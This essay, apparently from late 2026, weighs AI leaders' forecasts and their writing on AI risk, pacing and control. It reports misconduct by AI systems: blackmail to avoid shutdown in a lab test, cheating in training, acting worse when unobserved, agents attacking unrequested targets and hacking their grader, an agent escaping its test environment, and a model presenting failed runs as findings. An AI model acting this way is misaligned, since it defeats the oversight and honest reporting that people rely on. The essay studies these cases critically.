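The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is more famous, but it is a weaker example of an insight. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is a claim about where a certain function equals zero, and it helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he had proved it by working with Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every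 step. A group of independent mathematicians ran the proof through several checking programs and confirmed it the next day.

Nobody has yet extracted the idea behind the proof. When Alpöge tried to produce a version for human readers, it passed 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. The mathematician Terence Tao had said in March that his field prizes the problem partly because a solution should require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Claude may have found one, but mathematicians will need months to tell. They have made more progress with AI's earlier proof of a weaker statement. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have unpacked that proof,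 and quotes one mathematician who called its implications "staggering".

In August, Anthropic asked a research version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. It failed, but it raised the proven minimum share of zeros that obey the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. The full proof followed only about three months later. Williams notes that superforecasters had given only a 10% chance that another Millennium Prize problem would be solved by the end of the year, and that Tao had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September had been only the second solution to any of the seven prize problems, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. People might soon have proved the Riemann hypothesis without AI, however. Alessandro Maria Masullo had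 written a 900-page draft proof that way, which mathematicians are still checking.

Altman's forecast for 2027, robots that "can do tasks in the real world", is so loose that, taken literally, it was met in 1961, when General Motors put a robot arm to work in a car plant. He presumably meant robots that can handle varied work without a programmer scripting every movement. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026) describes a trial in which a humanoid robot running the company's models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines and succeeded 96% of the time. This was a proof of concept on one kind of task, and at one attempt a minute, a 4% failure rate would mean more than two mistakes an hour for someone to correct. Still, even on the stricter reading, the forecast needs only modest further progress and has a year left.

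### Ninety per cent of the code

Amodei's forecast about code is the easiest of his predictions to grade because it has a date and a number. He told the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and might be writing "essentially all of the code" within a year. Fortune (2025) took him to mean all the code that anyone produces, and on that reading he was plainly wrong. A month after the six-month deadline, Michigan Public's *Tech CEOs say the era of 'code by AI' is here* (2025) reported that some software engineers were sceptical of such claims.

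A more charitable reading limits the forecast to Anthropic. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* checked this version a little over seven months after the forecast, using public remarks and private conversations with Anthropic employees. It mainly counted code merged into a shared code base. By this measure, AI was writing around 50% of the code across the company, and about 90% on only a minority of teams. Including single-use scripts would bring the total closer to 90%, but most people wouldn't interpret the forecast that way. Amodei had told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then added "on many teams".

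Anthropic did pass Amodei's threshold later. Boris Cherny, who leads work on its coding tool Claude Code, said in January 2026 that AI was writing "pretty much 100%" of the company's code (Fortune, 2026). The securities filing described in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (October 2026) is a better source, because a company can face legal penalties for misleading investors. According to the filing, Claude made over 90% of code contributions in September 2026. Anthropic was therefore between about one month and one year late, which fits Todd's finding that what company leaders expect within six months tends to take six to eighteen.

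The threshold turned out to matter less than it seemed to in 2025. Redwood Research had warned that even at 90%, engineers would probably be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce large amounts of code with little value. According to the filing, each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. METR, however, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving only about twice as fast as before. The two figures measure different things over different periods, but the pace of progress clearly rose far less than the amount of code.

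At Davos in January 2026, Amodei made the bolder forecast that AI might be handling most of the work of software engineers within six to twelve months, a period that ends next month. Anthropic estimated in a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. That work is broader than software engineering, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so it can't show whether the forecast is right. But such a steep rise in six months makes the forecast seem less far-fetched than it did in January.

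In April 2025, according to Michigan Public, Zuckerberg said that within a year AI would "probably" do "maybe half the development" on one of Meta's projects. His version is harder to grade because he didn't say how development would be measured, and only Meta could check the result.

### Amodei's six properties

Today's best models have some but not all of Amodei's six properties of powerful AI. Outside mathematics and computing, they usually fall short of his more demanding standards, such as surpassing the most capable humans.

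| Property | Grade | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields | Partly met | Similar evidence outside mathematics and computing |
| 2. Every interface of a remote worker, used better than the best humans | Partly met | Reliability and expert skill |
| 3. Works alone for hours, days or weeks | Partly met | Projects that last weeks |
| 4. Controls tools, robots and laboratory equipment by computer | Met | Nothing, as Amodei sets no standard of skill |
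| 5. Millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed | Not yet due | Public figures on copies and speed |
| 6. Copies that collaborate as people do | Partly met | Evidence from large groups |

AI has clearly proved unsolved theorems, one of Amodei's examples for the first property. It also writes most of the code at leading labs, usually under human direction. There is no accepted test of whether it can write extremely good novels, another of his examples. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics, which offers some support for the prediction. He also cites the business professor Ethan Mollick, who calls the model "jagged AGI", a good name for a system that can outdo experts at one task and fail at an easier one.

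The second property is the ability to use a computer as a remote worker would. OpenAI reports that its GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of such work, and took roughly 40 minutes per task. A remote employee who failed more than a quarter of routine tasks would not be among the most capable humans. Games allow a direct comparison with experts. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a test in which models play the strategy game Slay the Spire by clicking on the screen. In six months, the leading models went from struggling to finish the game to winning over 90% of runs at the basic difficulty. But at the hardest level, the best model wins 20% of runs, compared with an estimated 85% for top players.

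Models can already work alone for hours, as the third property requires, but usually can't complete office projects that would take weeks. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports on AA-Briefcase, a test with 91 tasks drawn from multi-week projects. A model has to find what it needs among thousands of emails, chat messages, meeting transcripts and data files. The best model, Claude Fable 5, met every criterion on only 3% of tasks. Anthropic has since released better models, but a model would have to score far higher than 3% to complete such projects reliably.

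The factory trial meets the fourth property, which requires only that AI can control existing machines. General-purpose language models can also control machines. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had them operate a simulated humanoid in ten tasks, and the best model succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts.

Amodei expected computing clusters large enough for the fifth property by about 2027, so that deadline has not yet arrived. Outsiders would have trouble checking it anyway, because it depends on how many copies of its best model a lab can run on its own computers. As for the sixth, a worker agent already collaborates with a critic agent in the freelance tests, but two agents are far fewer than the "country of geniuses" Amodei described.

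Amodei assumes in his definition that these abilities arrive at about the same time, but so far they haven't. Superhuman mathematics came before competent administration. Few people would have predicted that order, and his phrase "country of geniuses" makes it harder to imagine.

### Why office work is behind mathematics

Epoch AI tested six recent models on its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a datacenter.

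Epoch had run an earlier round in October. Mantell and Stewart explain that it used 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, datacenter research and research design. Each model received about as much background as a new employee would, and had its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help. Graders checked the result against a list of requirements, and a score of 100% meant that Epoch could safely hand the task to the model.

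The leading models scored 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, warn that this doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to automation, since they may have met the easier requirements. In one of their examples, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their text limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about those models' abilities. A supervisor who trusted the write-up would have drawn a false conclusion, which is worse than having no experiment.

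In mathematics, a model can avoid this kind of mistake because a program such as Lean rejects every invalid step. The model can fail a thousand times and still produce a correct proof. No program can check whether an experiment is badly designed or a chart is cluttered. Williams suggests that the intelligence needed for the Riemann hypothesis may not carry over far beyond mathematics and coding, and Epoch's results fit that explanation. If he is right, the autumn's proofs are weaker evidence for the arrival of powerful AI than their fame suggests. Amodei wants a virtual biologist, and much of a biologist's work is deciding which experiment to run and how to interpret a messy result.

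But Epoch's test is also stricter than ordinary employment, where people get comments on a draft and revise it. Epoch removed one task, making basic charts, because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. The headline result therefore depends partly on which tasks remain, since removing those that models have mastered tends to make it look as if they have mastered none.

The models are also improving fast. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% in November, and Claude Fable 5.2 later scored 82%. If the two rounds are comparable, the top score rose by 17 points in about a month. Together with the rise in freelance work from 2.5% to 15.8%, this suggests that the gap between mathematics and office work is temporary, though how long it will last is unknown.

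### Jobs, output and growth

Amodei made his best-known economic forecast in May 2025, when he told Axios that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10 to 20%. In November 2026 US unemployment was 4.0%, though hiring had stalled and payrolls shrank by 6,000, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (December 2026). For the forecast to come true, unemployment would have to rise by at least six percentage points by May 2030.

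Company announcements show only a small effect so far. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that employers attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month (Fortune, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, December 2026). Goldman also estimated that construction jobs tied to datacenters were 319,000 above trend. But layoff counts leave out people who were never hired, and Amodei's warning is mainly about them.

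*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) ranks occupations by how much of the work AI could do and compares employment across them. The first version, in 2025, used records from the payroll company ADP and compared workers within the same firms, so that one employer's bad year would not distort the result. In the 2026 version, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers.

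The 19% gap may overstate the share of these jobs that AI has destroyed. The gap would be the same if employment fell by 10% in exposed occupations and rose by 11% elsewhere, perhaps because the same graduates took different work. Still, if the gap opened when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and keeps widening at the same average pace, it will reach about 40% by May 2030. Amodei's warning of "half" would then be exaggerated but right about the direction.

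Evidence from other countries is weaker. The Banque de France found in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (October 2026) that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI, but it found no fall in total employment in those occupations. According to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026), Statistics Canada found that youth hiring had also dropped in jobs with little exposure to AI. In Canada, at least, a weak economy could explain much of the apparent effect of AI.

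The company leaders also expect AI to make each worker far more productive, but so far it has increased the amount of code much more than the supply of software. The researchers Demirer, Musolff and Yang followed the work from writing code to releasing software to users' downloads. AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). If activity rose by the full 180%, each release now takes more than twice as much coding activity. People still have to decide what to build, test it and find users for it.

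*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, July 2026) reports a more favourable result. It followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered its staff to double their output with AI. Proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. This is good evidence that the extra code worked, but weaker evidence that it was useful, because developers ordered to produce twice as many changes can split their work into smaller pieces.

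National statistics show no sign yet of an AI productivity boom. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent...* (November 2026) that output per hour was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, a growth rate at the low end of the range for the past two years. At that rate, output per hour would double in 33 years, compared with about seven years at 10% annual growth, the lower end of the range Amodei thinks may be possible.

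Total output has grown faster, at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (November 2026). But one quarter is a short period, and Axios attributes the upward revision to consumer spending and investment driven by the AI build-out. Spending on datacenters counts towards output as soon as companies build them, whether or not the AI they run ever raises productivity. The boom therefore shows that investors believe the abundance argument, but it would look much the same for a while even if they were wrong.

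Workers are receiving a smaller share of national income. Pay and benefits made up 49.6% of it in the third quarter, and 2026 may become the first year below 50% since records began in 1929, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy...* (December 2026). AI is only one possible cause, but the decline is the opposite of what the company leaders hope for if most people are to share in the gains through their wages.

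Altman's claim that prices fall tenfold each year should be testable every year by finding the cheapest current model that matches GPT-4o. The newest models' prices don't test the claim, because capability has changed too. Claude Fable 5.2 is far more capable than GPT-4o, and its price, according to Mowshowitz, is $40 per million output tokens, four times GPT-4o's price in August 2024.

### Have the capability forecasts done better?

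The forecasts about what AI can do have a better record than those about its economic effects, mainly because more of them have reached their dates. Altman was right about novel insights, and Amodei's forecast about Anthropic's code came true at most about a year late, a small error compared with Tao's guess of 2050. Most of the economic forecasts have not failed, but they run to 2030 or beyond and many lack a threshold, so they were less risky to make. Altman's forecast for Helion, one of the few with an early date, was wrong.

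Capability forecasts should also do better in future, because a lab can help make its own come true by spending more on training, and it sees the results of unreleased models months before anyone else. Neither advantage helps much in forecasting the economy, because people outside the lab decide whether a hospital changes how it works or an insurance company hires another graduate. Altman and Amodei may deserve credit for their forecasts of AI, but that doesn't automatically make their forecasts of wages and growth reliable.

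## What the essays say about danger, from 2024 to 2026

Altman and Amodei both warned of catastrophe long before they wrote about abundance. In February 2015, ten months before he helped found OpenAI, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". According to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024), the company was founded partly out of fear that humans might lose control of AI, and its founders thought a nonprofit would be a safer place for AGI than Google. Amodei began working on AI risks in 2016, five years before he co-founded Anthropic. In a 2023 interview he put the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation at 10 to 25%.

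The leaders' joint warnings peaked in May 2023. Altman, Greg Brockman (OpenAI's president) and Ilya Sutskever (then its chief scientist) published a short post on governing superintelligence. The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* quotes their view that it would have "power beyond any technology yet created". They proposed an international inspection agency like the one for nuclear energy, and suggested that developers might agree to limit how much the best AI could improve each year. They also thought that trying to stop superintelligence altogether might fail even with worldwide surveillance. About a week later, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, which called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement proposed no specific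 measures, so people who disagreed about what to do could all sign it.

By the following spring, Altman had decided that the best way to make AI safe was to put it into many people's hands, so that they could get used to it and find its flaws. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence, disagreed. He left the company in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman posted *The Intelligence Age* four months later.

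### How much room the essays give to danger

Most of the essays that followed are much quieter about danger than the 2023 statements, and Altman's are the quietest.

| Essay | Space given to danger | Dangers named | What the author wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Intelligence Age*, September 2024 | A few sentences | Disrupted jobs, wars over scarce AI | More chips and energy |
| *Machines of Loving Grace*, October 2024 | Parts of the introduction and the chapter on government | Dictatorships strengthened by AI | Democracies that stay ahead |
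| *Reflections*, January 2025 | A few sentences | None in particular | Gradual release |
| *Three Observations*, February 2025 | A few paragraphs | Mass surveillance, unequal gains | More power for individuals |
| *The Gentle Singularity*, June 2025 | About 225 words | Misaligned AI, concentrated control | Alignment, then wide access |
| *Personal Superintelligence*, July 2025 | A few sentences | Unspecified safety problems, central control | Care over what to release openly |
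| *Abundant Intelligence*, September 2025 | Almost none | Too little computing power | A gigawatt of new AI infrastructure a week |
| *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, November 2025 | Much of the essay | Loss of control | Narrower, contained systems |
| *The Adolescence of Technology*, January 2026 | Nearly all of it | Five classes of risk | Transparency laws, chip export controls |
| *The Future is for Everyone*, August 2026 | Its main theme | Control by a few | Superintelligence for everyone |

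In *The Intelligence Age* Altman concedes that the story won't be entirely positive, but writes that "the upside is so tremendous" that people owe it to the future to find a way through the risks. He describes changes in the labour market and a shortage of chips and energy that could reserve AI for the rich and make it a cause of wars. He doesn't mention extinction or loss of control. In *Three Observations* he expects some decisions made for safety to be unpopular. He still generally prefers to give individuals more power over AI, because he thinks the likely alternative is authoritarian governments using it to watch and control their populations.

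Amodei begins *Machines of Loving Grace* by explaining why he usually talks about risk, partly because he thinks work on it has more leverage. The essay discusses danger mainly in its chapter on peace and government. Amodei sees no structural reason why AI should favour democracy, since it could improve a dictator's propaganda and surveillance. He therefore wants a coalition of democracies to gain a clear lead in powerful AI by securing its own chip supply, keeping chips from adversaries and "scaling quickly". In 2024, then, he proposed going faster as part of the response to one danger, which is in tension with what he asked for two years later.

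### The two-step plan in "The Gentle Singularity"

Altman offers a plan for dealing with the dangers near the end of *The Gentle Singularity*. He says developers should first solve alignment, so that they can "robustly guarantee" that AI acts on what people collectively want in the long run. Then they should make superintelligence cheap and widely available, and keep any person, company or country from having too much of it. His example of misaligned AI is the social media feed, which keeps people scrolling by exploiting their short-term preferences at the expense of their long-term ones. He expects mistakes, some of them serious, but trusts society to adapt. He wants users to have a lot of freedom within "broad bounds" that society sets.

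In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thanked Altman for publishing the essay but accused him of trying to convince readers that everything will be fine when "very clearly the default is for everything to be not fine". He wrote that people can adapt to a great deal, but not to something that kills them, or to a competitor that is better than they are at everything and takes the resources they need. Altman also gives no hint of how to solve alignment or how hard it might be, and he doesn't start the conversation about the bounds that he says the world should start as soon as possible.

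Mowshowitz also thinks the plan contradicts itself. If every AI agent acts on what humanity collectively wants, users can't have much freedom to make their agents do something else. Altman doesn't say who would set or enforce the "broad bounds" on that freedom. He could answer that the law also combines freedom with limits, but the law has legislatures to write it and courts to enforce it.

Mowshowitz's claim about the default outcome is less well supported, because he mostly asserts it in this post rather than arguing for it. His other criticisms don't depend on it. A reader who put the chance of disaster at only 10% would still want to know how developers were supposed to carry out the plan's first step.

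Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, whom Mowshowitz quotes, objected to Altman's social media example because a feed that wastes its users' time is still doing what its owner wants. Lifland worries more that developers won't be able to align a superintelligence with any goal. Altman's example makes alignment look like a matter of choosing the right goal, but getting a superintelligence to pursue the chosen goal may be harder.

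### Amodei's five classes of risk

Seven months later Amodei devoted *The Adolescence of Technology* to the subject. He asks the reader to imagine being a national security adviser when his country of 50 million geniuses appears in about 2027, and lists what there would be to worry about:

- **Autonomy.** AI systems might develop hostile goals and overpower humanity. Amodei wants better training, research into what goes on inside models, public reports of bad behaviour, and laws that force every frontier lab to be open about its safety practices.
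- **Misuse for destruction.** A terrorist or a disturbed loner might use AI to make a biological weapon. Labs should block such requests, and companies that make DNA to order should have to screen for dangerous sequences.
- **Misuse for seizing power.** A government or company might dominate everyone else with drone armies, surveillance, personalised propaganda and superhuman strategic advice. He would refuse to sell China advanced chips, and would ban democracies from using AI for mass surveillance or propaganda at home.
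- **Economic disruption.** Besides job losses, he fears that a few people will become so rich that they control government policy.
- **Indirect effects.** Fast progress in biology might change human minds for the worse, and people might become addicted to AI or let it run their lives. He has few remedies here beyond the hope that trustworthy AI will help.

Amodei rejects two opposite views about AI autonomy. The first is that a machine trained to follow instructions could never do anything dangerous unprompted. Against this, he cites a laboratory test in which Anthropic's researchers told Claude it would be shut down, and it sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled the shutdown. Models from other labs often did the same. In another experiment, researchers told Claude not to cheat in training environments where cheating was possible. It cheated, and in Amodei's account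 it then decided that it must be a "bad person" and began behaving destructively in other ways. The researchers fixed this by telling Claude to cheat whenever it could and explaining that this would help them understand the environments.

Amodei disputes the view that powerful AI will inevitably seize control. The usual argument for it is that developers train a model to achieve many different goals, and money, access and influence help with nearly all of them, so the model learns to seek power whatever its task is. It then does the same in the real world, at humanity's expense. Amodei thinks people who hold this view mistake a vague argument about incentives for a proof, and that the argument assumes a model pursues one narrow goal single-mindedly. He writes that, according to Anthropic's research, models absorb a wide range of humanlike characters from the text they learn from, and later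 training mostly selects among those.

He accepts the more modest argument that models pick up strange behaviours for many reasons, and that some of these behaviours will be persistent and destructive. That is enough to make a very capable system dangerous if people can't control it well. For instance, a model might imitate the rebellious machines of science fiction, or conclude that it is playing a video game whose goal is to defeat everyone else.

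He directly disagrees with Mowshowitz, because he denies both that something must go wrong and that it will "by default". His reasons support a weaker conclusion. If nobody can predict a model's behaviour from first principles, as he says, that counts against confident optimism as much as confident pessimism. Tests before release can't settle the question either. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised some of its safety tests as tests, and another model behaved worse when researchers altered it internally so that it believed nobody was evaluating it.

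Amodei argues that AI could give people who want to kill at random the skill to release a plague. Such people usually lack that skill, and those who have it usually also have a doctorate, a career and a lot to lose. Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested that its models might already double or triple the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. If that likelihood is tiny to begin with, it stays tiny when doubled, so the number of people who try matters at least as much. Amodei admits that few may have the patience for a project that takes months, and calls this the best objection to his view, but he doesn't want to rely on it. As evidence that other barriers are weak, he cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers fulfilled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 flu. Anthropic runs a filter to block dangerous answers, which adds close to 5% to the cost of running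 some models, and he fears that competitors will go without one to save money.

In January 2026, Amodei also named AI companies among those who might seize power. He ranked them behind the Chinese Communist Party, democracies with advanced AI, and undemocratic countries with large datacenters, and remarked that it is "somewhat awkward to say this as the CEO of an AI company". He argued that a lab has the best models, the expertise to use them and daily contact with millions of people, whom it could "brainwash" through its products. He thought ordinary corporate governance, which exists to protect shareholders, probably couldn't prevent such abuses. As a mild remedy, he suggested that companies might publicly promise not to stockpile military hardware, let individuals use huge amounts of computing power without accountability, or turn their products into propaganda. He proposed no outside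 body with the power to enforce these promises.

### Whether anyone could stop or slow AI

Near the end of the essay, Amodei writes that the idea of "stopping or even substantially slowing the technology" is "fundamentally untenable". He argues that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that if one company stopped, others would build it nearly as fast, and that if every company in the democratic world stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going. He can't see how to persuade those countries to stop, because the technology is so valuable and an agreement would be so hard to enforce. He sees room only for "a slight moderation", in which democracies keep chips and chip-making equipment from autocracies and use some of the resulting lead to build more carefully.

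Elsewhere in the essay, he gives a reason to doubt this. He calls chips and the tools to make them "the single greatest bottleneck to powerful AI", and thinks export controls on them mostly work. If a handful of countries can use chips to hold China back, they may also be able to use them to enforce a limit on everyone. Enforcement would still be hard, because inspectors would have to find out what each datacenter was doing. But a technology that depends on a few factories is easier to restrain than one that, in his words, can "almost be said to emerge spontaneously" from data and computation.

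Eight months later Amodei gave up part of the claim. "We must slow the pace," he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). One reason was that AI had been improving much faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The other was an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. As Amodei describes it, the agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the system that graded them. The damage was small, but he feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers.

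Amodei had seen little sense in proposals for a pause in 2023 because, he later explained, the models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. Studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He changed his mind because today's models go wrong in ways that researchers can learn from, and he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed that every frontier lab give outside evaluators the access of an employee, that labs in democratic countries agree on standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and that governments then seek a global arrangement, as far as they can verify one. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access.

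On 30 November Amodei outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", but he wanted compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and a speed limit. Under the limit, a lab could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones for perhaps 60 to 90 days after developing it. Anthropic would voluntarily try a 14-day version, which could lengthen over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Anthropic also postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, mainly to improve security and alignment, as Landymore (2026) reported in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*.

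Safety writers found this far too little. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström had compared the September proposal to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he wrote that after reading the sequel he thought slowing to 85 would have been a more accurate comparison. He supposed that six more generations of Claude might separate the start of runaway self-improvement from truly dangerous AI, in which case the 14-day waits would total 84 days.

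In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) used his group's forecasting model to estimate the effect of the delays. A 60- to 90-day wait for every improvement from January 2027 would push back the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay them by about two and four weeks, respectively. Postponing one training run by six weeks while other research continues would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. These figures are medians of very wide ranges, and they come from people who already wanted a longer delay. Still, it makes sense that the training delay would have so little effect, because researchers can keep improving their methods in the meantime.

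Lifland also answers the argument that authoritarian countries would keep developing AI during a pause. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. He would resume only if China proved determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing. A pause on these terms would shrink America's lead without letting China win, the outcome Amodei fears.

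Much of the disagreement is about how long alignment will take. Amodei thinks a year or two could make a large difference, and that a lead of about that length might be enough. Lifland thinks getting the risk very low would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, so he considers an international deal necessary. Neither can show that his estimate is right. But if Lifland's is roughly correct, Amodei's measures would leave most of the risk in place, even if every American lab adopted them.

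### Altman and Brockman's proposal for limits

OpenAI's language had been changing over the same year. In April 2026 Altman wrote in *Our principles* that a good outcome "is not guaranteed". OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* described the company as "clear-eyed about the risks" and called for powerful systems to stay subject to human control. In August SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026) reported that Altman said he was worried about a few companies or people controlling AI. By September OpenAI was more worried about the AI systems themselves. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for stronger safeguards and international coordination in *An Alien Mind* (2026), and later that month the company paused training of its most capable models after an agent escaped its test environment.

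On 18 November Altman told the New York Times that control could pass to AI by accident or by design. He and Brockman agreed that handing over control would be a "terrible idea" but differed on the risks and safeguards, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026). Twelve days later, hours after Amodei's essay appeared, the two published a joint essay, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that every frontier lab should be willing to say the same.

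They propose two principles: superintelligence should have limits on how much smarter than people it may become, and a lab should have to show that its safeguards are good enough before it passes each threshold. The limits can rise as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. The first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. The same rules should apply to all labs, so that cautious ones don't fall behind.

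The essay lacks most of the details that would make this a rule. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the essay doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs obey it, or what would happen to a lab that didn't. Stephen Downes (2026), commenting on *People must remain in control of the future*, called it "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". Downes is about right if each lab judges its own safeguards, but too harsh if an independent body judges them, because that body could refuse to let a lab continue.

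### Perplexity as a yardstick

To measure progress towards a limit, Altman and Brockman suggest perplexity, which they call their "closest approximation of model IQ". Pachocki had proposed it the week before and published OpenAI's own results going back to GPT-3.5. Perplexity is another way of expressing the loss, the measure of prediction error behind the scaling laws. Suppose a model reads a text of *n* words and gives the words that actually come next the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ. Then

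loss = −(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*, and perplexity = e^loss.

A model that gives three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4. On average it is as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so a lab would limit capability by agreeing not to go below a minimum perplexity.

The measure changes smoothly as models improve, so it doesn't reach a ceiling as most benchmarks do. A member of METR's staff, quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), thinks it is much better than a limit on computing power alone, because a lot of recent progress has come from using computing power more efficiently. Mowshowitz welcomes it as one measure among several. A drawback for a lab that publishes the figures is that its rivals learn where it stands.

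Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and a co-author of the original scaling laws, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to work with OpenAI on shared measures. He calls loss an excellent research tool but warns that basing a limit on it has drawbacks that a complete system for pacing AI would have to make up for. He also notes that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. A lab could therefore keep to a cap on perplexity and still make its models more capable.

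Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives a rough estimate of how much progress a cap on perplexity would miss. He compared models whose weights are public and found that, among those with the same perplexity, capability still rose 52% as fast as it did at the frontier of such models, with a 95% confidence interval of 35 to 75%. If this holds for the leading labs, which Ivanov isn't sure of, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. The true slowdown would probably be smaller, because labs would move money and researchers to methods the cap doesn't cover.

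Perplexity is also a poor measure for the proposal, which aims to limit AI relative to people. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that humans are worse at predicting the next word than even fairly small language models. AI therefore passed us on this measure years ago, long before it could do most of our work. A model's perplexity can't show how far ahead of people it is, so someone would have to decide by other means which score is too low.

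### Changed minds or changed emphasis

Neither man has changed his mind about whether AI is dangerous. Altman expressed the same fear in his 2015 remark about the "greatest threat", the 2023 statement he signed and his November 2026 essay, but left it out of his 2024 and 2025 blog posts. Amodei was more consistent, and acknowledged in *The Adolescence of Technology* that *Machines of Loving Grace* concentrated on the positive side.

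Amodei changed his mind about slowing down. In January he called it "fundamentally untenable", and in September he wrote that "we must slow the pace", though he has opposed a complete stop throughout. His two reasons explain why he came to want a slowdown better than they show that one is possible, which he had denied. Faster progress gives anyone who refuses to cooperate more to gain, although an alarming incident may make governments more willing to talk. He mentions one encouraging sign, a hotline between the United States and China for reporting AI incidents.

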